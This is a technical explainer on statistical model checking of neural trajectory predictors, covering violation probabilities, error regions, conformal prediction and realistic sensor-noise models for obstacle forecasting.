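# Statistical model checking of neural sequence predictors: estimating the probability of a large error

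## What statistical model checking measures in a sequence predictor

Statistical model checking estimates how often a system breaks a precisely stated rule. A computer runs the system many times under random conditions, records whether the rule held each time, and uses the count to estimate a probability. Because the count comes from a sample, the result can be wrong, but the user chooses beforehand how often that may happen. Computer scientists developed the method in the early 2000s for systems too large to analyse in full. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) lists applications from hardware to biology and cybersecurity. For a neural network that forecasts a sequence, the rule limits the forecast error, so the method estimates the probability of a large error.

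### A predictor and a run

A sequence predictor is a trained model that maps a history of observations to a forecast of the next steps. Suppose a drone records the position of a moving obstacle at regular intervals. The predictor takes the last ten positions and forecasts the position at each of the next ten steps, which are called the horizon. Other predictors use different lengths. The one in *Predictive Collision Management for Time and Risk Dependent Path Planning* (2020) takes the last 16 observations of an obstacle and returns 4 future points, while the vehicle predictor in *Risk-aware Vehicle Motion Planning Using Bayesian LSTM-Based Model Predictive Control* (2023) returns only the coordinates for the next step.

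Many sequence predictors are recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network processes the history one observation at a time and carries along a list of numbers, the hidden state, which it recomputes after each observation. Kurtz and Lin (2018), in *Toward Verifiable Real-Time Obstacle Motion Prediction for Dynamic Collision Avoidance*, give the rule for the simplest version, which in slightly shortened notation is

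h_t = σ(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)

where x_t is the observation at step t, h_t is the hidden state after it, W, U and b are numbers set in training, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. After the tenth observation the hidden state depends on all ten, and a last layer computes the forecast from it.

Simple recurrent networks often do badly when something far back in the history matters. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the usual remedy. It adds a second list of numbers, the cell state C_t, and three "gates", f_t, i_t and o_t, whose entries lie between 0 and 1:

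C_t = f_t ⊙ C_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ C̃_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(C_t)

The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The network computes the gates and the candidate values C̃_t from the current observation and the previous hidden state. Each entry of f_t sets how much of the old content in the matching cell entry is kept, from almost none near 0 to almost all near 1. The gate i_t sets how much of the candidate enters the cell, and o_t sets how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. If an obstacle swings back and forth, a cell entry can therefore store information about the obstacle's last turn for many steps.

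In each run of the check, the sampler draws an obstacle's path of twenty positions, for instance from a simulator. It adds random measurement noise to the first ten, feeds them to the network, and compares the network's ten forecasts with the actual last ten positions. If an error of up to one metre is acceptable, the error region runs from zero to one metre. If the errors in a run are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7 metres, the eighth lies outside the region, so the run contains a violation even though the forecast recovers afterwards. The sampler records only whether the run contains a violation.

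### From searching states to sampling runs

Classical model checking determines, without using probability, whether a model with finitely many states satisfies a property written in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, a property of a lift might be that after every call from a floor, the doors eventually open there. The checker searches all the states that the model can reach and either proves the property or produces a counterexample, a path on which the property fails.

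Probabilities come in with the Markov chain. A discrete-time Markov chain consists of a set of states and, for each state s, the probabilities P(s, t) of moving next to each state t, which add up to one. The next move depends on the present state alone, so if an obstacle's next move depends on its last ten positions, the state has to contain all ten. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Temporal logic gains an operator for probability to match. For the obstacle predictor one can write

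P≥0.95 [ G≤10 inside ]

where "inside" is true at a step if the error lies in the error region, and G≤10 means "at every one of the next ten steps". The formula is true if at least 95% of the probability falls on paths that stay inside.

A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can calculate such a probability numerically if it can represent the whole chain, but that is often impossible. For example, if an obstacle can make one of nine moves on a grid at each step, a path of twenty positions has nineteen moves, so there are 9¹⁹ possible paths (more than 10¹⁸) from a single starting point. If positions are measured in fractions of a metre, the number of paths is practically unlimited. Computer scientists call this growth the state explosion problem.

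Sampling avoids this problem because a computer can generate one random path without storing the others. Two papers founded the method. Younes and Simmons (2002), in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, used random paths to test hypotheses. They mainly targeted event-driven systems whose timing was too complex for any existing symbolic method, and their approach required only a way to generate sample paths. Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, used random paths to estimate the probability itself.

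Hérault and colleagues also measured the benefit of sampling by running PRISM and their own sampling tool, APMC, on the same desktop computer. They used the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which people around a table share forks, and checked the property that if one of them is hungry, somebody eventually eats.

| Philosophers | States in the chain | PRISM, seconds | APMC, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
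| 3 | 770 | 0.4 | 35 |
| 10 | 4.21 × 10⁹ | 12 | 125 |
| 20 | 1.77 × 10¹⁹ | 137 | 387 |
| 25 | 1.14 × 10²⁴ | 2,470 | 531 |
| 30 | not available | out of memory | 823 |
| 100 | not available | out of memory | 8,364 |

PRISM was much faster with few philosophers, and it stayed faster than sampling up to 20 because it stores the chain in a compressed symbolic form. Beyond that, sampling was faster. Unlike PRISM, APMC gave an estimate with a tolerance of 0.01, based on paths of limited length (65 steps for 30 philosophers). *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems* (2004) similarly describes the numerical approach as highly accurate but heavy on computation, and the statistical approach as less accurate, with only probabilistic guarantees. PRISM now offers both, and its manual page *Statistical Model Checking* recommends sampling for very large models because the simulator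 works from the model's description and never builds the chain.

### The yes-or-no trial

Statistical model checking requires deciding, at the end of each run, whether the property held. A finite run can refute the claim "the error always stays inside the region" but can't confirm it, because a violation may still occur later. A step bound solves this problem. For example, "the error stays inside the region for the next ten steps" can be decided after ten steps.

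Younes and Simmons put a time bound on their temporal operators for this reason. Hérault and colleagues also tried to check some unbounded properties, those that, once true on a path, stay true however the path continues. But the sampled paths must then be long enough, and the necessary length can grow exponentially with the number of states. Budde and colleagues explain that a tool that checks unbounded reachability must still detect when a run can no longer reach its goal. In general, it has to store visited states to do so, and it loses the small, constant memory use that makes sampling attractive. A forecast avoids these problems because its horizon bounds the number of steps.

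Now let X equal 1 if a run contains a violation and 0 if it does not. The violation probability p is the probability that X = 1, and the success probability is q = 1 − p. (Many papers, Younes and Simmons's among them, write p for the probability that the property holds.) Each run is then a Bernoulli trial, like the toss of a biased coin whose bias nobody knows, and if the runs are independent the number of violations K among n runs follows the binomial distribution:

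Pr(K = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The obstacle's motion, the sensor noise and the thousands of weights in the network affect the count only through p. Independence is a real condition, however. A thousand overlapping windows cut from one recorded flight are not a thousand independent runs.

The sampler runs the network as in ordinary use and never has to analyse what the layers compute. A larger network makes each run slower, but for a given p it does not change how many runs are needed. Methods that analyse the weights can be more limited by network size. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) reports that earlier methods for verifying neural decision policies scale poorly when the network has many layers and neurons.

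The trials can be used to estimate p or to test whether it is below a limit, say 5%. If 30 of 1,000 runs contain a violation, the estimate is 3%, and a confidence interval shows how far the true value may lie from it. In Hérault and colleagues' estimation procedure, the accuracy and confidence that the user wants determine the number of runs in advance, regardless of the number of states. Testing p against a limit gives only a yes or no, but it can take far fewer runs. Younes and Simmons used Wald's sequential test for this, which stops as soon as there is enough evidence. A few runs are often enough when p is far from the limit, but the test needs many more when p is close to it, and very near the limit the user has to accept either answer.

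### Why average error is not enough

Developers usually judge a predictor by its average error on test data, which can be low even when large errors are too frequent. Suppose the largest of the ten errors in each run is always 0.3 metres for one predictor. For a second predictor, it is 0.1 metres in 95 runs out of 100 and 3 metres in the other five. The second has the lower average, 0.245 metres against 0.3, but with a limit of one metre its violation probability is 5%, while the first predictor's is zero.

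The average error gives an upper bound on p. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative error reaches one metre is at most the mean error divided by one metre. This bound is 24.5% for the second predictor and 30% for the first, so it is loose and ranks the two in the wrong order. Averaging the squared errors would give the second predictor the worse score in this example. It would still mix the size of errors with their frequency, because one error of 3 metres would count as much as 900 errors of 0.1 metres.

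A network with a perfect test score can also assign probability to sequences that the test never produces. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) examines a small GPT-2 network that forecasts the sequence of manufacturing operations for a machine part. One version, trained on 15% of the data, got every test sequence right under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next operation. Yet the network assigned over 9% of its probability to sequences that greedy decoding never selects, and drawing operations at random from its distribution will sometimes produce them. The 9% is not itself a violation probability, because some of these sequences may be good plans. But since the decoding rule determines which sequences can occur, the definition of a run must include that rule, along with the history and the noise.

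### How the method reached neural networks

In 2018, Kurtz and Lin applied statistical model checking to an LSTM that predicts an obstacle's motion. The term "deep statistical model checking" refers to a different use, in which the network makes decisions rather than forecasts. It comes from the conference paper *Deep Statistical Model Checking*. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues extended that paper with larger experiments in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (2022).

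Gros and colleagues start with a Markov decision process, a model in which each state has several possible actions, each with its own probabilities for the next state. The probability of a crash in such a model depends on how the actions are chosen. If a trained network chooses an action each time the checker gives it the current state, the process becomes a Markov chain from which the checker can sample. They tried this on Racetrack, a grid game in which a vehicle must reach a goal line without hitting a wall and each attempt to accelerate fails with a probability of 20%.

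The average was misleading here too. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, the training curve showed a slight rise in the average return, a score that rewards reaching the goal quickly and penalises crashes. Gros and colleagues then estimated the probability of reaching the goal separately for each cell of the map, to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. Overall, that probability had risen as well, but in an area near the start it had dropped below 0.25, which the training curve could not show.

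In the experiments, which used maps with up to almost 150 million states, the number of runs per cell hardly grew with the size of the map and depended far more on the network. Mediocre networks took longest to check, because badly trained networks almost always crashed and good ones almost never did, which made both quick to check. Checking whole maps cell by cell still took a lot of computation, and the scaling study used 158,377 hours of processing.

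These results apply differently to predictors because in Racetrack the network's output moves the vehicle, so an early mistake changes every later input. A forecast does not change the obstacle's path, so the sampler can draw the true future without running the network. This no longer holds when a drone steers by the forecast and the obstacle reacts to the drone.

Exhaustive methods have also been applied to neural networks. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a language model writes the weights of a policy network, the model checker Storm computes the probability that the resulting Markov chain satisfies the required property, and the language model revises the weights in response. Spieker and colleagues build a chain directly from a sequence model by following every next token with a probability of at least 0.5% and tracking the probability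 they cut off. Their manufacturing model has a vocabulary of 53 tokens, and the chains stay small. A network that forecasts positions in metres has no finite list of possible next values, so checking it requires either dividing space into cells or sampling.

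## Defining a large error

Before the first run, the user has to define which event counts as a violation. For a forecast of ten positions, this means deciding what to compare the forecast with and how to combine the ten errors into one yes-or-no result. The user also needs an error region, whose limits can come from the application, the predictor's estimate of its uncertainty, or recorded trajectories.

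### The true future or the undisturbed forecast

Let x be the true history, ε the measurement noise, y the true future and f the predictor. The sampler can compute two different distances:

error = ‖f(x + ε) − y‖

change = ‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖

The error is the distance between the forecast and the place where the obstacle actually goes. The change is the distance by which the noise moves the forecast. The change is easier to measure because it needs no record of the true future, but on its own it puts no limit on the error. A predictor that always forecasts the same point has a change of zero, however wrong it is. The error of the noisy forecast is at most the error of the undisturbed forecast plus the change. If the undisturbed forecast is within 0.6 metres of the truth and the noise moves it by at most 0.3 metres, the noisy forecast is within 0.9 metres. TrajPAC, a verification method for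 pedestrian predictors, has a separate robustness definition for each distance. A check for collision avoidance should use the error, because whether a drone hits the obstacle depends on where the obstacle actually goes.

### From ten errors to one verdict

Researchers usually score trajectory predictors by two averages. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) defines the average displacement error as the mean distance between forecast and true position over the horizon, and the final displacement error as the distance at the last step. A rule that the error must never exceed one metre depends on the worst step, so neither is the right quantity for it.

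Forecast A is the earlier example, whose error peaked at 1.2 metres at the eighth step and then fell. Forecast B is off by 0.6 metres at each of the first nine steps and by 0.9 metres at the tenth.

| Forecast | Average error | Final error | Worst-step error | Within one metre throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 m | 0.7 m | 1.2 m | no |
| B | 0.63 m | 0.9 m | 0.9 m | yes |

A does better on both standard scores, but only A contains a violation. For predictors that output several possible futures, researchers often use a "best-of-N" score, which counts only the future closest to the truth. This score is even less suitable here, because a drone can't know in advance which future will be closest.

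A probability can also refer either to one step or to the whole horizon, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose the error has a 95% probability of staying within the region at each of ten steps. If the steps were independent, the probability of staying inside at all ten would be 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 50% if no run has more than one bad step, because the ten failure probabilities of 5% then add up to 50%, and 95% if all the bad steps fall in the same runs. Real errors usually lie between these extremes, since a forecast that is far off at one step tends to be far off at the next.

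A drone that plans ten steps ahead needs a guarantee that covers the whole horizon. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so a 95% guarantee over ten steps, derived from per-step figures alone, requires 99.5% at each step. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), on a robot that balances on a ball, gives its guarantee for each step separately and notes that one for the whole horizon would require larger regions.

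Even that figure applies only to the times when the error is measured. An obstacle moving at four metres per second travels two metres between measurements half a second apart, and *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) states that its guarantee does not cover the moments in between. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) covers them by assuming a limit on how fast the position can change. If that assumption holds only with some probability, the probability that it fails must be subtracted from the guaranteed probability. A definition must also cover runs in which the predictor returns nothing usable. *Predictive Semantic Safety* assigns these runs an infinite error so that a predictor cannot benefit from failing on hard cases.

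### Limits set by the application

The simplest error region is a tolerance based on how the forecast will be used. If a drone stays 1.5 metres from an obstacle's forecast position, and the two collide if their centres are less than half a metre apart, an error of up to one metre cannot cause a collision. Because this limit is the same for every predictor, two predictors can be compared fairly, and neither can get a better result from having a larger region.

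However, a fixed distance can be a poor guide to danger. If an aircraft must stay above 750 metres, a forecast that is 40 metres too high does no harm at 3,000 metres but may hide a violation at 760. The user can instead state the limit as a property of the future trajectory. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) does this in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for describing how measured quantities change over time. In its examples, a simulated F-16 must stay at or above 750 metres at each of the next 200 steps, which cover two seconds, and a simulated car must stay within 2.25 of the middle of the lane after the first ten seconds. Another rule, which no single distance limit could express, allows the car to deviate by more than 1.25 if, within the next five seconds, it begins a five-second period below 1.25.

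### Regions supplied by the predictor

Many predictors return a Gaussian distribution for each future step instead of a single point. It has a mean μ, which serves as the forecast, and a covariance matrix Σ, which gives the size and direction of the expected spread. Together they define an ellipse around the forecast:

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ c

If the true position in the plane follows this distribution, it lies in the ellipse with probability 1 − e^(−c/2). That probability is 39% for c = 1 (the "one-sigma" ellipse), 86% for c = 4 and 95% for c = 5.99. Kurtz and Lin use prediction ellipsoids of this kind as their error region.

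But the true positions may not follow the network's distribution. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues trained the same LSTM-based pedestrian predictor with three training objectives. On the dataset's footage of a street called ZARA, all three versions had an average displacement error of 0.42 metres. Yet their one-sigma ellipses, which should contain 39% of the true positions, contained about 67%, 90% and 35%. The version whose ellipses contained 90% was trained with a penalty on large values of the left-hand side of the formula above. A network can reduce that value by enlarging Σ, without moving its forecast closer to the truth.

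Counting how often pedestrians left their one-sigma ellipses would rank this version first by a wide margin, although its forecasts were no more accurate than the others'. No pedestrian would ever leave an ellipse that covered the whole street. The probability is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the region, for example the median length of the ellipse's axes at each step. Regions can also be too small. On another scene, the two-sigma ellipses from the version with the ordinary objective contained about 67% of the positions instead of the expected 86%.

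### Regions computed from held-out data

Conformal prediction computes a region from the errors that the predictor makes on data it has not seen in training. To get a region that holds over the whole horizon with a probability of 90%, the user proceeds as follows:

1. Train the predictor and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Take 999 further trajectories, the calibration set, and forecast each of them.
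3. For each trajectory, record the largest error over the horizon.
4. Sort the 999 values and take the 900th smallest. Call it C.
5. Around each position of a new forecast, draw a circle of radius C.

For k calibration trajectories and an allowed failure probability δ, the general rule is to take the value with rank ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With k = 999 and δ = 0.1, the rank is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900.

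To prove this, we rank the new trajectory's largest error together with the 999 recorded ones. If the new trajectory comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The error is at most C exactly when its rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. The formula uses k + 1 because the ranking includes the new trajectory.

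The proof assumes that the trajectories are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* that successive positions within a trajectory are not exchangeable. The procedure therefore uses one value per trajectory. The guarantee also fails if later obstacles move differently from the recorded ones. But it holds for any predictor, including a poorly trained network or a simple physical formula, and for any shape of error distribution.

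In statistical model checking the user fixes the region and estimates the probability, whereas in conformal prediction the user fixes the probability and computes the region. Both can start from the same sorted list of errors. If 940 of the 999 values are at most one metre, the estimated success probability for a one-metre limit is about 94%, and the 900th value, the conformal radius for 90%, is at most one metre. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, note that a less accurate model gets a wider interval at the same level of guarantee. With conformal prediction, therefore, only the size of the region reflects the quality of the predictor.

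Conformal prediction can also correct elliptical regions supplied by the predictor, by scaling them until they contain the intended share of held-out positions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), this correction brought the coverage of a vehicle predictor's ellipses close to the 95% target. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues object that such a correction uses up data, which is already scarce in small trajectory datasets, and does not improve the underlying uncertainty estimate. They prefer to train the predictor to produce accurate ellipses from the start, but coverage in some of their results was still several percentage points off target, and training alone does not guarantee coverage.

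### What the 90% averages over

The probability of 90% is an average over both calibration sets and new trajectories. Once the user has drawn a particular set of 999, the region's true coverage is fixed, but it may be somewhat above or below 90%. Across calibration sets, the coverage follows a beta distribution, with a standard deviation of just under one percentage point in this example. About half of calibration sets therefore give a region that covers less than 90%.

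*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) demonstrates this on 49,787 trajectories from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city traffic. The predictor was a formula that assumes constant speed and heading, and the experiment measured its error after six seconds. The experiment used 1,000 calibration sets of 1,000 trajectories each, and only 55.4% of the sets gave a radius that covered at least 90% of the remaining trajectories.

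A user with only one calibration set may want more certainty, and can get it by taking a slightly higher rank. With 999 trajectories, the 912th smallest value gives 90% confidence that the region covers at least 90% of new trajectories. This is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, with separate numbers for confidence and coverage. In the nuScenes experiment, the equivalent step gave an average radius of 24.8 metres, only slightly more than the true 90th percentile of 23.8. But a circle of 24 metres radius is wider than most streets, so for this simple predictor even a valid guarantee is of little use to a planner.

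The 90% coverage is also an average over all histories. If one trajectory in ten contains a sharp turn, the region could miss all of those trajectories and still reach its target. One remedy is to give more weight to calibration trajectories that resemble the present one. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) reports that this brings coverage closer to the target across the input space. But when few similar trajectories are available, a single extreme error can make the region very large.

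### Long horizons and the size of the region

The largest error over the horizon usually occurs near the end, because forecasts get worse with time. Using it as the radius at every step therefore makes the early circles much too large. Earlier work avoided this by computing a separate radius for each step and applying the union bound, with a failure probability of δ/T at each of T steps. That method is also wasteful. Cleaveland and colleagues instead multiply the error at each step t by a weight α_t before taking the maximum:

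R = max(α₁R₁, …, α_T R_T)

The radius at step t is then C/α_t, so if the first step has ten times the weight of the last, its circle has a tenth of the radius. An optimisation program chooses weights that sum to one and make C as small as possible. The program must use a separate set of trajectories, because weights fitted to the calibration set would make the errors in that set look smaller than those of a new trajectory.

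They compared the two methods on a simulated crowd, using an LSTM that forecast 20 positions over 2.5 seconds and a target of 95% coverage for the whole horizon. The weighted maximum's circles contained all 20 positions in 95.6% of runs on average. The union bound's circles were considerably larger and did so in 99.5%. The union bound requires 99.75% coverage at each step, and with roughly 600 calibration trajectories, the rank formula then selects the largest calibration error at that step. If errors at the 20 steps were independent, 99.75% at each would give about 95% overall, so the excess coverage comes largely from large errors occurring together in the same runs. For the altitude of a simulated F-16 over 25 steps, coverage was 95.3% with the weighted maximum and 99.3% with the union bound.

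More recent work uses the same idea. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) replaces a union bound with the weighted maximum. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* fits one ellipsoid to all steps together. In four simulated settings, at horizons of three and ten steps, the ellipsoid was typically smaller than the corresponding box based on the union bound. *TRACE-CRC* (2026) also counts a forecast as failed if any step leaves its region, and adjusts the radii to the difficulty of each case. It reached 93.3% coverage for a target of 90% on forecasts of radio channels rather than motion.

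None of these methods stops the regions from growing with the horizon. In the vehicle experiments of *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026), lengthening the horizon from 30 to 50 increased the volume of one type of region from about 2 to 21.9, while average coverage stayed at 95%. Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2026) warn in *eCP* that the regions can become too large to be informative over long horizons. They propose averaging the predictor over symmetric versions of the same scene, which provably reduces the errors in a certain average sense.

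The size of a prediction region is easier to judge from a radius in metres at each step than from a volume. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) compares three shapes of region for forecasts with 24 coordinates. All three had about 90% coverage, but their volumes differed by a factor of more than 10⁹ on one pedestrian scene. In 24 dimensions, that corresponds to a factor of only about 2.5 in the length of each side.

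### Conformal prediction for temporal-logic properties

Lindemann and colleagues apply the same ranking to properties such as "the altitude stays at or above 750 metres". They turn the property into a margin, here the lowest altitude over the next 200 steps minus 750. A positive margin means the property holds. For each calibration flight, they subtract the true margin from the margin that an LSTM forecasts, so a large difference means the forecast was much too high. With 5,680 calibration flights and a failure probability of 5%, C is the 5,397th smallest difference. During a flight, a monitor can then report that the property will hold if the forecast margin is greater than C.

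An all-clear is wrong only if the forecast margin is too high by more than C, which happens in at most 5% of all flights. Because this limit applies to all flights, the share of all-clears that are wrong can be higher than 5%. If the monitor gave the all-clear in only one flight out of ten, the guarantee would allow up to half of the all-clears to be wrong. In the experiment, the difference stayed within C in 96 of 100 test flights, and no all-clear was wrong.

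An indirect version computes a region for the altitude at every step and then takes the lowest altitude inside those regions. It shows at which step the property might be violated, but it relies on the union bound. For 200 steps and a total failure probability of 5%, each step is allowed a failure probability of only 0.025%, and a finite region requires at least 3,999 calibration flights. Lindemann and colleagues had enough flights for this, and the indirect version was more cautious than the direct one. For the car, they had only 200 calibration drives and used the direct version alone. With a limit of 2.25 on the distance from the middle of the lane, it wrongly indicated that the car would stay within the limit in one of 100 test drives under one steering controller and in none under the other.

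## Choosing the distribution of inputs and noise

The violation probability p depends on the distribution D from which the sampler draws each run's true history, true future and measurement noise. For the same predictor and error region, p can be near zero if the obstacles in D fly straight and near one if they turn sharply. More runs bring the estimate closer to the value of p under D, but they don't correct for differences between D and the conditions in which the drone will fly. The user therefore has to justify D separately, with evidence about the obstacles and the sensors.

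### What the usual choices assume

A common way to build D is to add independent Gaussian noise to recorded histories. Kurtz and Lin use the same noise model, but with simulated obstacles. Their predictor takes displacements (the changes in position from one step to the next) as input, and they add noise with mean zero and variance σ² independently to each displacement. This noise model assumes that errors average zero, are independent of each other, and are almost never larger than a few standard deviations.

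Recorded histories pose another problem because they already contain sensor errors. If the errors in the recorded displacements have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and the sampler adds independent noise of the same size, the total noise in the predictor's input has a standard deviation of about 0.14 metres. The recorded futures, which serve as the truth, also contain errors.

Other users know only a limit on the noise. They draw each error uniformly from an interval, so the noisy history lies somewhere in an input box around the recorded one. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) bounds the noise on battery and turbine data by a percentage of the signal, with noise on one measured quantity or all of them, at one instant or throughout the series. It also notes that even sensor providers sometimes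 don't know where the noise comes from, which is a good reason to work with limits alone. Its method computes the possible outputs for the whole set of noisy inputs and needs no probabilities. A sampler needs probabilities, and choosing a uniform distribution is an additional assumption. For example, ten positions in the plane have 20 coordinates, and the chance that all 20 errors exceed 90% of their limit is 10⁻²⁰. Uniform sampling therefore practically never reaches the corners of the box, where errors add up the most, whereas a proof over the box covers them.

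Noise can also be proportional to the signal. A network usually receives normalised inputs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and many robustness studies add the noise after this step. Naseer (2024), in *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks*, objects that real noise affects the raw signal. If one input is a distance of up to 100 metres and another a speed of up to 10 metres per second, a normalised error of 0.01 means one metre for the first and 0.1 metres per second for the second. Naseer instead makes the error a percentage of each raw reading:

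Δx_i = 0.01 · ε · x_i

Noise proportional to the input value is reasonable for a sensor whose error grows with the measured quantity. It makes little sense for position coordinates, because the noise then depends on where the user puts the origin. With 1% noise, an obstacle 100 metres from the origin along one axis has an error of one metre in that coordinate, but the same obstacle has no error if the origin is placed at its position. If the inputs are displacements instead, a stationary obstacle never has any noise.

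Finally, a synthetic generator can produce the motions. *Two-step dynamic obstacle avoidance* (2023) trained an LSTM on trajectories sampled from two artificial kinds of motion, one random and one periodic. A generator can supply any number of independent runs, and the true future is known exactly. But p then applies only to the generator's obstacles, and if the same generator produced the training data, the check cannot show how accurate the predictor is on other motions. Kurtz and Lin draw every move at random with equal probabilities, which they regard as a worst case for a predictor that relies on regular patterns.

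### Correlated errors

Whether errors are independent can matter more than how large they are. Consider an obstacle that moves along a line at constant speed, and a predictor that averages the last ten observed displacements and forecasts a move of that length at each of the next ten steps. Each observed displacement has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Leaving aside any error in the current position, the forecast for the tenth step is wrong by ten times the average error, which is simply the sum of the ten errors:

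10 × (e₁ + … + e₁₀) / 10 = e₁ + … + e₁₀

If the errors in the ten displacements are independent, their variances add up to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so the sum has a standard deviation of 0.316 metres. If the sum is Gaussian, it exceeds one metre in either direction with a probability of 0.16%. Suppose instead that the sensor has a single Gaussian bias in each run, also with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, which affects all ten displacements equally. The sum of the errors is then ten times the bias, so its standard deviation is 1.0 metres and the probability of exceeding one metre is 31.7%.

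Many sensors lie somewhere between these two cases. A simple model for them makes each error partly a copy of the previous one:

e_k = ρ e_{k−1} + √(1 − ρ²) z_k

The z_k are independent Gaussian numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and ρ is the correlation between successive errors. The square root keeps the standard deviation of each error at 0.1 metres. The table compares five noise models that all have this standard deviation.

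| Errors in the ten displacements | Standard deviation of the forecast error | Chance of more than 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by independent errors in position | 0.10 m | practically zero |
| Independent | 0.316 m | 0.16% |
| Correlated, ρ = 0.5 | 0.51 m | 5.0% |
| Correlated, ρ = 0.9 | 0.85 m | 24% |
| One shared bias | 1.0 m | 31.7% |

A million runs with independent noise would estimate the 0.16% probability of a large error to within about 0.01 percentage points. If the real sensor has a shared bias, this estimate would still be too low by a factor of about 200.

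The first row of the table differs from the second because an error in one position makes the displacement before it too long and the one after it too short. These errors cancel in the sum, except for those in the first and last positions. A constant offset in all positions cancels in the displacements and shifts the whole forecast by the same distance, but a constant error in the displacements is an error in speed and grows with the horizon. Position errors can cause large speed errors when readings are close together. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) gives the example of positions recorded every half second with an error of 0.5 metres, which can make the calculated speed wrong by 1.0 metre per second. A forecast that extrapolated this speed for five seconds would be off by five metres.

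Successive errors in position estimates are often strongly correlated. In *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry*, Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski (2026) tested four programs that estimate a vehicle's own position, most of them by combining laser scans with motion sensor data, and found a correlation close to 0.99 between successive errors. These errors also affect obstacle tracking, because a drone needs its own position to place an obstacle on a map.

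The same experiments show that software can greatly understate its uncertainty when it wrongly assumes that errors are independent. One of the programs, Fast-LIO2, matches about 5,700 laser points per scan with its map and treats their errors as independent. Under that assumption, a scan should determine the position to within 0.7 millimetres, but on the track in question the actual error was around six centimetres. Errors in calibration, timing and the map displace all the points of a scan together, so averaging does not remove them. To make the program's stated uncertainty match its errors, Rønning and colleagues would have had to count each scan as only one or two independent points. For all four programs, the regions that should have contained the true position 90% of the time almost never did.

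### Bias, jumps and gaps

Independent zero-mean noise leaves out several kinds of sensor error. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists bounded bias and random jumps alongside ordinary measurement noise, and *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) treats missed detections as one of two basic kinds of error. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) describe a vehicle's perception as the real scene plus an error. They include in this error missed and invented objects, wrong labels, wrong measurements, and how all of these change over time. Some of the earlier error models they review have memory and can reproduce such changes, for example with hidden Markov models or recurrent networks. But most of these models rely on private data, so they are hard to compare.

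Even the recordings that researchers use as ground truth can contain bias. A rotating laser scanner takes about 100 milliseconds per turn, during which a car at 30 metres per second moves three metres. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, found that annotators had often placed the box around a vehicle where the scanner detected it, although the box's timestamp was slightly different from the time of detection. They recalculated the positions in ten sequences from each of three datasets, using the time of every laser point and a model of vehicle motion. Some original boxes were up to 2.5 metres from the corrected ones. The differences were mostly along the direction of travel and grew with speed. The boxes tended to be too far ahead in Argoverse 2 and too far behind in MAN TruckScenes.

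The corrected positions are also estimates, and the Argoverse 2 sequences were the ones with the fastest traffic, so 2.5 metres is not a typical error. Still, zero-mean noise would be the wrong model for either dataset. With an error limit of one metre, a recorded future that is wrong by more than a metre can make a perfect forecast count as a violation. Justo Miro and colleagues also added random errors of the size found in Argoverse 2 to its test annotations. The measured position error of an object detector rose from 0.46 to 0.65 metres, although the detector had not changed.

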